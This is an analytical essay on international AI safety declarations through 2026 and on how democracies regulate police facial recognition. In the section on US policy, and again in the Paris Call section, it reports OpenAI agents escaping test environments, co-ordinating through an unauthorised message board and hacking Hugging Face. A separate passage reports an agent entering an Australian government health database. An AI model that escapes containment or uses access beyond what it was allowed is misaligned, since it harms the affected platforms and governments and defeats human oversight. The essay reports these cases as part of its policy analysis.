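| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Developers that signed, by supporting independent evaluators | No mention of testing before release | "Commit", but "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |

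The OECD principles do not require developers to test AI systems. The closest they come is in the definitions, where the 2024 list of phases in a system's life puts testing before release. But the OECD adds that the phases need not happen in that order. A company that released a model in March and tested it in April could still claim to be managing risk at each phase.

The Hiroshima code changed all three elements by narrowing the duty from everyone to the developers of the most advanced systems, specifying when it applied, and naming the dangers. Under the code, developers should test their systems in secure environments, using both their own staff and independent outsiders, with methods such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The G7 listed seven kinds of risk for them to consider. Three are dangerous abilities in the strict sense: helping to make chemical, biological,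 radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and copying themselves or training other models. The rest range from interference with critical infrastructure to discrimination and disinformation.

The code does not specify any test result that would stop a release. It says developers should publish the findings of the red-teaming they used to judge whether a model was fit to leave the development stage, but they make that judgment by their own criteria. The preamble rules out systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, though the G7 did not define "substantial".

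The code's passage on testing also has organisations "commit" to devote attention to the dangers, although governments wrote the sentence and no company had to endorse it. The commitment applies only to companies that choose to adopt the code.

Two days later at Bletchley, a larger group of governments kept the focus on frontier developers but dropped the wording on when testing should happen and on outside testers. In return, they stated the developers' responsibility more strongly than the OECD had. The smaller group that met on the second day restored the wording on timing, but only in the British chair's statement.

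The Paris Call brought the biggest change in who is bound, because companies signed it themselves. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text and lists the signatories, which are nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The promise on testing is heavily qualified. Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders where that is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and the same sentence later adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The promise requires no change from developers that already let outsiders test their models, and other developers can probably claim that it requires none from them.

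In another, firmer passage of the Call, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation by third parties. This commitment could matter a good deal in countries that have such standards, but elsewhere there is nothing to comply with. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which goes further than the transparency reports in the Hiroshima code because readers could compare different developers' results.

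Over seven years, the duty moved from everyone to named companies, and the main verb changed from "should" to "commit". But the October 2023 text is still the clearest of the four on timing.

### How the drafters leave room

The most common device is the qualifying phrase. The word "appropriate" occurs more than thirty times in the eight pages of the Hiroshima code, about half the time in a phrase such as "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". This flexibility is reasonable because the G7 invited universities and public bodies to endorse the code as well as large companies, and a security programme that suits a trillion-dollar company would be absurd for a university laboratory. But while a regulator or a court eventually defines the word when it appears in a statute, under soft law the developer interprets its own duty and can conclude that it had none.

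Governments also use "as appropriate" for their own duties. At Bletchley they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, where the phrase applies only to acting.

Undefined terms also make a text easier for every government to accept. The G7 defines "advanced AI systems" as, more or less, the most advanced AI systems. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) suggests that this was probably deliberate, to let the code keep up with the technology. That seems plausible, since a definition based on the computing power of 2023 would have become outdated quickly. But the loose definition leaves a mid-sized developer unable to tell whether the code applies to its model. Every signatory could also accept the term "risk-based approach" because each already had its own meaning for it.

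A list of aims lets each government add its own concern without all of them having to agree on how much risk is acceptable. The G7 code lists seven risks, including weapons, bias and a chain reaction of harm that could affect an entire city, but it does not rank them or define when any of them becomes unacceptable. To set a threshold, the governments would have had to agree on how dangerous a model must be before its developer holds it back. Ministers at the Seoul summit raised that question six months later but postponed answering it.

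Both Hiroshima texts also state that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementing what they have agreed, and the Bletchley Declaration has a similar clause. Such clauses are compatible with regulatory coherence, but they set no minimum for implementation, so a country could satisfy them with anything from a detailed statute to a leaflet.

The texts also pair every danger with a benefit. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds the same balancing of opportunities and risks across the UN, the OECD and the summits. This balance lets a government that wants regulation quote the Bletchley Declaration's passages on catastrophic harm, while one that does not can quote those on "pro-innovation and proportionate" governance.

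The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, an earlier version of the Hiroshima principles, lacked some of these devices. Its eleventh principle was headed "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits". The final text replaces "controls" with "measures" and omits audits. Under the draft, developers should "commit" to safeguards on personal data and copyrighted material, particularly before and during training. In the final version, the G7 merely encourages them to manage data quality. The G7 also added "where technically feasible" to the duty to mark AI-generated content. It removed systems that "violate human rights" from the list of unacceptable ones, but kept systems that pose substantial risks to human rights.

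A few edits strengthened the text, adding evaluation reports to the information developers should share and datasets to the things they should secure. The watermarking edit may also have been realistic, since a promise to mark all content is worth little if the method fails. Overall, though, the text became weaker before governments agreed to it. The two versions don't show which government wanted which change.

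### The case against the Hiroshima texts

Critics made two complaints about the result: that it was mostly old, and that it was too vague to use.

The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells argued in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence* that the opening declarations added little, if anything, to existing commitments. On this reading, the eleven principles reduce to about five: managing risk, transparency, exchanging information on incidents, security, and marking AI-generated content. A typical developer could not show that it had followed the principle on addressing the world's greatest challenges. The principle on personal data and intellectual property is worse, because it presents what the law in many places already requires as a voluntary good deed. Sanchez-Graells would have preferred G7 governments to renew their promise to enforce those laws.

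Inflection, one of the American developers concerned, praised the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for building on the commitments that companies had made at the White House in July 2023 and for applying them outside the United States. This supports the critics' view that much of the code was not new. It also suggests that the code may have brought those commitments closer to being a baseline, because all seven members and the European Union were requesting what companies had promised to one government.

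The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Sanchez-Graells pointed out that developers should act in proportion to risk, yet the G7 offered no method for assessing risks or sorting them into levels. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who are sympathetic to the code, also conclude that it is too unspecific to be of much practical use. They propose several repairs:

- a glossary of agreed terms, including criteria for what counts as an advanced system, such as the computing power used in training or the size of the dataset;
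- a fuller list of typical risks, and categories that sort systems by their potential for harm, perhaps borrowing from the EU's AI Act;
- standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing information about incidents;
- certification for high-risk advanced systems, regular audits, and a way for people harmed by AI to obtain redress.

These vary widely in difficulty. Standard formats require governments to agree only on a questionnaire, and the G7 has since moved in that direction with its reporting framework. A glossary also looks achievable. According to the OECD's 2024 report, the European Union and the Council of Europe both took the OECD's revised definition of an AI system into their own legal texts, which shows that governments can share a carefully drafted vocabulary. Risk categories are harder, because adopting Europe's would require the United States, Japan and Britain to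 accept part of a legal structure that they had chosen not to build. Certification would require them to accept even more of it.

Larger claims about the texts are hard to support without some of these repairs. The revised OECD principles contain no test whose results one country could accept from another, although Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, described them as a "blueprint for global interoperability".

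### Looseness as the price of agreement

Defenders of the Hiroshima texts can reply that the United States, the European Union and Japan would not have agreed to the same text without loose wording. The EU was finishing a binding law while the other two preferred guidance, so a code with thresholds and audits would have clashed with at least one of their approaches. As it was, the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) contained the same code as the Japanese foreign ministry's version, and all the G7 leaders welcomed it in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023).

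Sanchez-Graells noticed the same thing but drew the opposite lesson, that if the EU and a British government opposed to new regulation could both support the code, perhaps it required little of either. Both readings fit the facts, so we can't tell from the agreement alone which is right.

The overlap between the code and the G7 members' national rules may show only that the drafters described existing practice accurately. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the code with the members' frameworks and found a large overlap, but they also observe that the code was built on policies those members already had.

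A stronger defence of the code is that it was a first step. The G7 called it a living document, to be followed while governments worked on something more lasting and detailed, and promised to review it. An agreed list of subjects does give later negotiators something to tighten. On this view, the code should be judged by whether its wording became firmer over time.

The testing clause gives limited support to the defence that qualified wording is needed to win governments' agreement. By 2026 companies had signed in their own names, which is real progress, but the words about testing before release had not returned. Neither the United States nor the European Union signed the Paris Call, so their differences cannot easily explain its qualifications. The drafters now needed companies to agree too, and a phrase such as "consistent with existing practices" suits a developer at least as well as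 it suits a government.

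## Agreeing when the United States rejects international rules

Most frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are American. When Canada or Norway signs a declaration, these companies take on no new duty unless they sign it too, or a country where they do business turns it into law. The United States could impose such duties itself, but since January 2025 its government has rejected international rules on AI, starting with its refusal to sign the Paris summit statement. Its allies have responded by agreeing on less, by bargaining with Washington for access to American models, and by writing tougher texts without the United States.

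### What Washington objects to

The White House set out its policy in full in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The administration welcomed co-operation among like-minded countries and wanted allies to buy American AI. But it criticised international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G7, for too often promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. It also said that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance technology. The complaint about vagueness has some basis, since people who favour regulation also call the G7's code vague.

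Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took this position in a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2025. He said that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI and that the United States would permanently lead the world in the technology, according to the summary in *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic article from the Lexington Institute, an American think tank.

Events in 2026 made the dispute more urgent. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of their test environments, co-ordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the episode. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking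 AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk publicly supported it, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears overblown.

President Trump went further than Huang. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he called the existential threat a "hoax" on social media, then told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that proposals for international oversight were a "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

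Trump rejects international rules partly because he expects AI to matter more than the Industrial Revolution and does not want to stifle its growth. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him saying in the same speech that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot" and intends to stay there. He also distrusts the people warning about AI, whom he identified with those who had warned about global warming. And he thinks his government already has ample criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

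A more careful case for the American position starts with American companies, which build most of the frontier models and so would bear most of the burden of any international control. A body open to every country would also give China a say over those companies, and other governments would need a way to check that Chinese developers were following the same rules. Amodei, who wants international agreements, accepts that leaders still have to work out how to verify what models can do. Until they do, a government could reasonably fear that only the countries that kept to an agreement would slow down.

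That argument is weaker against an agreement among democracies. China would gain little if an American developer told the Canadian or Japanese government about a serious accident. Testing before release takes time that a Chinese rival may not spend, but the leading American companies have asked for common testing standards.

The US government also intervenes with American AI developers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration held up the release of the company's Mythos model, as Roytburg also reported. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes an executive order that created a voluntary framework for deploying frontier models securely. The United States has also made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. This record suggests that the administration accepts some control of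 AI, including by agreement with a rival, but doesn't want an international body to exercise it.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The day after Trump's speech, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting and argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. France convened the meeting as a briefing.

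The four speakers from outside government were Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face (whose platform OpenAI's agents had hacked), and Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported their requests, which overlapped a good deal. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. Altman also asked for fast and accurate reporting, as well as common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for warning of new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to assess frontier models and verify compliance.

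Responding for the United States, Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He added that Washington wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. He also said in the speech that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

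China didn't side with the executives either. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Fu objected to being shut out of American technology and Kratsios to being told what to do with it, so a text that satisfied both would have to be open to everyone and make very few demands.

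The executives' appeal deserves some scepticism. ABC News pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week or so after they first called for a slower pace. A company also risks little by asking for international standards when its own government is certain to refuse them. Still, industry leaders rarely contradict their president in front of the Security Council, and the appeal weakened the objection that the companies would never accept a baseline.

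AI incidents cross borders. On the day of the meeting, Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

### Agreeing on less at Kananaskis

Canada, which held the G7 presidency in 2025, had already secured American agreement to a joint statement on AI. At Kananaskis in June 2025, four months after the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, the leaders of all seven countries agreed a Statement on AI for Prosperity.

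The G7 leaders reached agreement by choosing subjects that didn't require any of them to restrain AI developers. They planned a competition, the GovAI Grand Challenge, to find ways of using AI in public services, and a network for governments to share what worked. They also backed a roadmap to help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI, and promised to work on AI's energy demand.

These are useful things to agree on, and some are specific enough for outsiders to check. The Kananaskis statement also kept the United States working with the other six on AI when it was not signing other texts. But the statement sets almost no baseline for frontier models. The Hiroshima code had dealt with testing and incidents, while in 2025 the same seven countries mainly agreed to use more AI. The Kananaskis statement did not withdraw the earlier code, so the G7 still has a common text on safety, though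 the United States agreed to it under a different administration.

This approach can keep all seven countries in agreement as long as they avoid the disputed subject, but it can't produce new commitments on that subject.

### Bargaining for access at Évian

Days before the leaders met again, at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. The ban gave the allies a more immediate worry, and gave European governments a clear example of the dependence on American technology they had long complained about.

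The leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", through which allies would share access to frontier models. At a working lunch with the heads of large technology companies, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that sharing was in their "mutual interest". According to *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (The National, 2026), she reasoned that Europeans and Americans already use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so both benefit if Europeans can safely use the best models.

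The argument is strongest for finance. If a new model can find weaknesses in banking software, European banks need it, or something equally good, to find those weaknesses before an attacker does. A European bank that fails can damage American ones. The argument is weaker for ordinary commercial uses, where Washington may see an advantage in keeping the best models at home.

The summit produced no joint declaration on AI, so the scheme had no agreed text behind it. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reported that the leaders had explored common principles for ensuring that countries could benefit from AI. President Macron said several democratic powers would start building a platform for co-operation in the following months to set common standards, including on cybersecurity. Macron hosted the Paris Call that November, and its signatories listed the Évian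 meeting among the work they were building on. They promised a common framework for evaluating models but made no commitment on who may use American models.

Unlike the other approaches, bargaining over access offers something to the United States, which wants allies to use American AI and doesn't want the models to reach its rivals. In return for access, allies could promise to guard the models carefully and test them by agreed methods. A government that dislikes "global governance" might find safety standards easier to accept as a condition of a trade deal.

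This approach also has clear disadvantages. A country that relies on American permission can lose it within days, as the June restrictions showed. Most of the world would be outside any such scheme. Partners may also be slow to criticise the United States for fear of losing their trusted status.

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more organised version, a coalition led by the United States. This is appealing because it would include the country where most frontier developers are based without requiring Washington to submit to the UN. The reply was that the coalition's standards must be enforceable, or it would just add another voluntary code. That seems right, but the United States would then have to enforce the standards against its own companies, and the Trump administration's framework for frontier models is voluntary. If Washington were willing to make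 such standards binding at home, there would be much less need for a coalition to persuade it, though the other members would still want a say in what the standards were.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Other governments decided not to wait. On 21 September 2026, the day before Trump's speech to the General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal that they hoped leaders worldwide would join. The text is less than a page long and appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

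The appeal had 22 signatures at the launch, from the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and from von der Leyen for the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later, and the appeal remained open to others. Canada and Germany were the only G7 members to sign. Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain signed, and so did Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so the group was not limited to democracies.

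The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should co-ordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
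- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

This is the firmest wording on testing in any of the multilateral texts since 2023. An institution that could verify compliance also goes well beyond anything the four AI summits agreed.

However, the leaders asked companies to adopt mandatory testing, which only a government can impose, because a company can drop any requirement it sets for itself. None of the signatories promised to pass a law requiring tests. They also didn't name any capability thresholds, so the question that ministers postponed at Seoul in 2024 was still open.

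The appeal's biggest weakness was that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were all missing at the launch. No developer signed either, since the appeal was for political leaders. France's absence was odd enough that the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique put it in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France was about to chair the Security Council meeting on the same subject, and Britain was planning its own initiative, so both may have preferred texts they could lead. That is a guess, but both signed a different declaration seven weeks later.

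Some campaigners thought the appeal was too slow for the danger. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, responded with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build more capable ones, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. The 21 September text doesn't mention it, and testing models before release might not catch it, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it.

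### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the annual Paris Peace Forum, Macron gathered about fifty people in Paris and by video. They included heads of government, researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The main difference between the resulting declaration and the Call for Control is that developers signed the declaration alongside governments.

The list of names changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. A day later, the Dutch government listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omitted one of the companies, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch copy also includes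 "verification" among the matters needing urgent results, a word missing from the Canadian copy.

The promises on outside evaluation are heavily qualified, but two others are firmer. The developers committed to build mechanisms that can shut down their models' operations, "including during training and internal use". Most earlier texts focused on release. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July, so a promise limited to released products would not have covered the best-known failure of the year. But the clause covers only operations within the developer's control. Once a company has published a model's weights for anyone to download, as Mistral and some of the other signatories do, it can't switch off other people's copies. The developers acknowledged that users can also strip the safeguards out of such models, but didn't say what they would do about it.

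The governments' firmest promise was to offer confidential whistleblowing channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Outsiders could check whether each country has done this, which isn't true of much else in the declaration.

The wording on other subjects is weaker. The governments "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. The signatories made a general commitment to share information about incidents, but on the details they only recognised the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This is surprisingly cautious, given that Altman, Amodei and Bengio had all by then asked the Security Council for common standards or shared reporting.

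The United States did not sign, though its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Musk's company xAI is missing from both lists, even though Musk had supported Amodei's call to slow down in September. Of the largest American developers, the declaration covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A rule that applies to OpenAI but not Google encourages undercutting even among American companies.

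Stanciuc noted that the text contains no shared limits on risk, which supports CeSIA's complaint that it lacks enforceable requirements. Developers promise to have a way of shutting a model down, but no test result obliges them to use it. The signatories set no deadline or penalty and assigned no organisation to check on them. As with the Hiroshima code, defenders can call the text a first step, since a common framework for evaluation could later lead to shared limits on risk.

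### How much of the G7 stood behind each text

The table leaves out Évian, where there was no declaration to sign.

| | Kananaskis statement, June 2025 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| Italy | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
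| United States | Yes | No | No |
| **G7 countries** | **7** | **2** | **4** |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | No |
| Frontier developers signed | No | No | Some |

The Call for Control column shows the signatories at its launch, and the Paris Call column those of 10 November.

The other six G7 countries were also divided over the two 2026 texts. Only Canada signed both, and Italy signed neither. Germany supported the tougher text in September but did not sign the one in November, though the German company Black Forest Labs did, as did Domyn from Italy. Washington's refusal therefore explains only part of the problem. If the other six had agreed on one text, American companies would have faced the same request from most of their largest markets in the rich world. Because they did not, each developer can choose which declaration to heed.

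Britain's position has changed the most. It joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit statement, but later signed the Paris Call without the United States. Three days after that, it agreed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

### The October ministers' meeting and the presidencies of 2027

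The G7's digital ministers still met on 20 October 2026, under the French presidency, and the meeting ended with a chair's statement. The presiding country issues such a statement on its own authority, so it can describe what ministers discussed even if some of them would not have signed it. Presidencies tend to use this form when members cannot agree on a joint text. That fits the rest of the year, as the leaders had failed to agree on an AI declaration in June and the United States had rejected global governance of AI at the UN in September. However, outsiders cannot tell from a chair's statement which parts the United States accepted.

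The G7 will probably find it harder to agree on new safety rules in 2027, when the presidency passes from France to the United States, as it did in 2020. The country holding the presidency sets the agenda. The United States could still take up subjects that suit it, such as cybersecurity, exports to allies or protecting models from theft.

Britain plans to use a different forum, the G20, which it will chair in 2027. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia as well as the whole G7. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the presidency. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that controlling AI would be central to the discussions and that Britain wanted a single set of global standards. After the Paris meeting in November, Britain still aimed to take international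 AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

The G20 includes both the United States and China, the countries that matter most for frontier models, which neither of the 2026 declarations did. But it works by consensus, so either country can block a text. Trump has rejected global regulation outright, and a single set of standards with verification is close to what he described as a scheme. If Britain insists on such standards, it will probably fail or get a text as mild as the New Delhi declaration.

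A narrower agreement looks more achievable. The American deal with China on AI incidents suggests that both governments see some value in warning each other when something goes wrong. Biological weapons are another possible subject. In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump offered to lead an effort to enforce the treaty that bans them, using an AI system to verify compliance. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop such weapons would complement that effort. An agreement on either subject would commit the United States and China to something specific, though it would not give developers a general duty to test their models before release.

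## How democracies differ over AI surveillance at home

Every G7 country has endorsed AI principles that mention privacy and human rights, but they disagree about what their own police and security agencies may do with AI. London's police scan millions of faces a year using a method that the European Union bans in principle, while San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in 2019. Institutions within one country also disagree. In 2026, two American courts reached opposite conclusions about how the Pentagon had punished an AI company that refused to allow mass surveillance.

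Most of the differences appear when police want to scan the faces of everyone crossing a crowded square, in real time, to find people on a watchlist. A camera films the crowd, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on the list. If the similarity exceeds a threshold the police have chosen, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. European law calls this real-time remote biometric identification because it identifies people at a distance and without their active involvement.

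### The square in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned police from doing this in publicly accessible places since February 2025, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrow. Under the text that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, police may scan the square only:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
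- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in one of the serious crimes in an annex to the Act, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

The annex lists murder, rape and armed robbery but not ordinary theft, so police could scan the square for a murder suspect but not for pickpockets. They could scan only to confirm the identity of someone they were already looking for.

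The police would also need permission. *Prohibited AI Practices*, a guide to the Act, explains that they must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, then seek approval from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The use must be limited to a set time, a set area and the people sought. In a justified emergency, the police can start scanning and request approval within 24 hours, but if refused they must stop at once and delete what they collected.

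These exceptions apply only where a country has passed a law to use them. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* notes that this could fragment the rules, with police scanning faces in one member state but not in its neighbour. Governments may set stricter rules than the Act does, but not looser ones. The European Parliament backed a full ban in June 2023 but gave way that December after three days of negotiation, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

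The ban covers only live scanning, which is its most important gap for ordinary policing. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats searches of recorded footage separately and does not prohibit them. Police who filmed a public square on Saturday could search the recording on Monday under looser conditions. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not say how long a delay must be before a search no longer counts as real-time.

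Under the national security exclusion in Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a domestic intelligence service scanned the same square to look for spies, it would need no authorisation under Article 5, though its own country's laws and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply. A system that the police also use for ordinary crime falls under the Act, because it is not used exclusively for national security.

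The last gap is that the EU AI Act's limits on police use of facial recognition do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part. Both countries have opt-outs from parts of EU justice policy, and these limits rest on the treaty article about data protection rather than the internal market article that supports most of the Act, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*.

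In 2025, Hungary's parliament outlawed Pride marches and allowed the authorities to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending was a petty offence, far below the EU AI Act's four-year threshold, but whether the Act's ban applied depended partly on whether the searches counted as real-time.

### The square in Britain

Police in England and Wales can use live facial recognition in public places with the approval of a senior officer rather than a judge. Parliament has passed no law specifically on facial recognition, so forces rely on their general powers, along with data protection, human rights and equality law and national police guidance. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, largely because individual officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. Forces responded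 by writing more detailed policies, and their use of the technology has since grown.

London's Metropolitan Police reported 203 facial recognition deployments in the year to September 2025. It scanned about 3.1 million faces and made 962 arrests, or one for roughly every 3,300 faces. It has since tried fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that these led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

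On 4 November 2026 the UK government announced a planned law on police use of biometrics in England and Wales. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the plan, which followed a ten-week consultation and a survey of 3,920 adults. Police would have to show that their use of the technology was proportionate and based on intelligence. A new independent watchdog would check compliance, and in extreme cases could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using it. Forces could use only systems that independent testers had checked for bias by age, gender and race.

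The British plan would still allow far more facial recognition than the EU does. Officers would need to believe that wanted people could be in the area, a condition that any busy square in London would probably meet, while police in the EU need a particular victim, threat or suspect in a serious crime. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Police Reform Bill would enact the plan, and that the biometrics commissioner supports the framework but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards. Until the bill passes, the existing mixture of laws applies, which the Home Office calls a "vast patchwork".

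### The square in the United States, Canada and Japan

The United States has no federal law specifically on police facial recognition. The Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches may limit how police use the technology, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether scanning faces in public counts as a search. Federal agencies mostly follow their own policies. In 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that immigration officers were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people in the street.

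States and cities have set their own rules, so an American's protection depends on location and may be absent altogether. Washington State generally requires a warrant for real-time identification, except in emergencies. Police may also ignore the rules that exist. A New Orleans ordinance restricted facial recognition, but *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that the city's police had for two years received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras. The police chief had paused the alerts in April.

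Canada has no specific law on police use of facial recognition either. Its federal privacy commissioner found in 2021 that the national police had broken the Privacy Act by using Clearview AI, a company that had collected billions of photographs from the internet without consent. A year later Canada's privacy commissioners jointly asked for legislation that would define when police may use the technology. In December 2025, still without such a law, Edmonton's police began testing body cameras that compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. The officers wearing the cameras received no alerts during the trial, and others reviewed the matches later.

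In Japan, police mainly search recorded images. Since March 2020 they have been able to compare pictures from security cameras and social media with a database of people they have arrested. The database held about 10 million photographs at the time. No statute deals specifically with live scanning. The nearest rule is a 1969 Supreme Court judgment, which recognised a freedom not to be photographed by police without good reason but allowed exceptions for evidence of a crime in progress. Scanning everybody in a square to find one person is hard to reconcile with that judgment. Public opinion has also limited surveillance. In 2021 the railway company JR East dropped a system for spotting certain former prisoners at stations after newspapers reported it.

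| | May police scan the square live? | Who approves it | Known practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Only for three purposes, where national law allows it | A court or independent authority | Varies by member state |
| England and Wales | Yes, under general powers | A senior police officer | Routine in London |
| United States, federal | No specific law | The agency itself | Phone app for immigration officers |
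| United States, state and local | From a ban to no specific rule | A judge in Washington State; often nobody outside the police | Live alerts in New Orleans until 2025 |
| Canada | No specific law | No set procedure | Body camera trial in Edmonton |
| Japan | No specific law; old case law suggests limits | No set procedure | Searches of recorded images |

Of these democracies, only the European Union has a general ban on live scanning, and only Britain has made it routine. They have no shared baseline, judged by whether a company faces similar duties in each. A supplier could sell a system for daily use in London that police in Brussels could use only in an emergency or for a serious crime.

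### How often the systems are wrong

The accuracy of live facial recognition depends a good deal on how the police set it up. Britain's National Physical Laboratory published the most useful test in 2023, after sending about 400 volunteers past police cameras among ordinary crowds. At the standard threshold, the system recognised 89% of those on the watchlist. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list held 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000.

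Even at these low error rates, many alerts can be wrong because wanted people are rare. Suppose 60,000 people cross the square and 20 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. The system would correctly flag about 18 people and wrongly flag about 10, so more than a third of its alerts would be mistakes. Cutting the watchlist to 1,000 would reduce the false alerts to about one. Raising the threshold would also reduce them, but the system would miss more wanted people.

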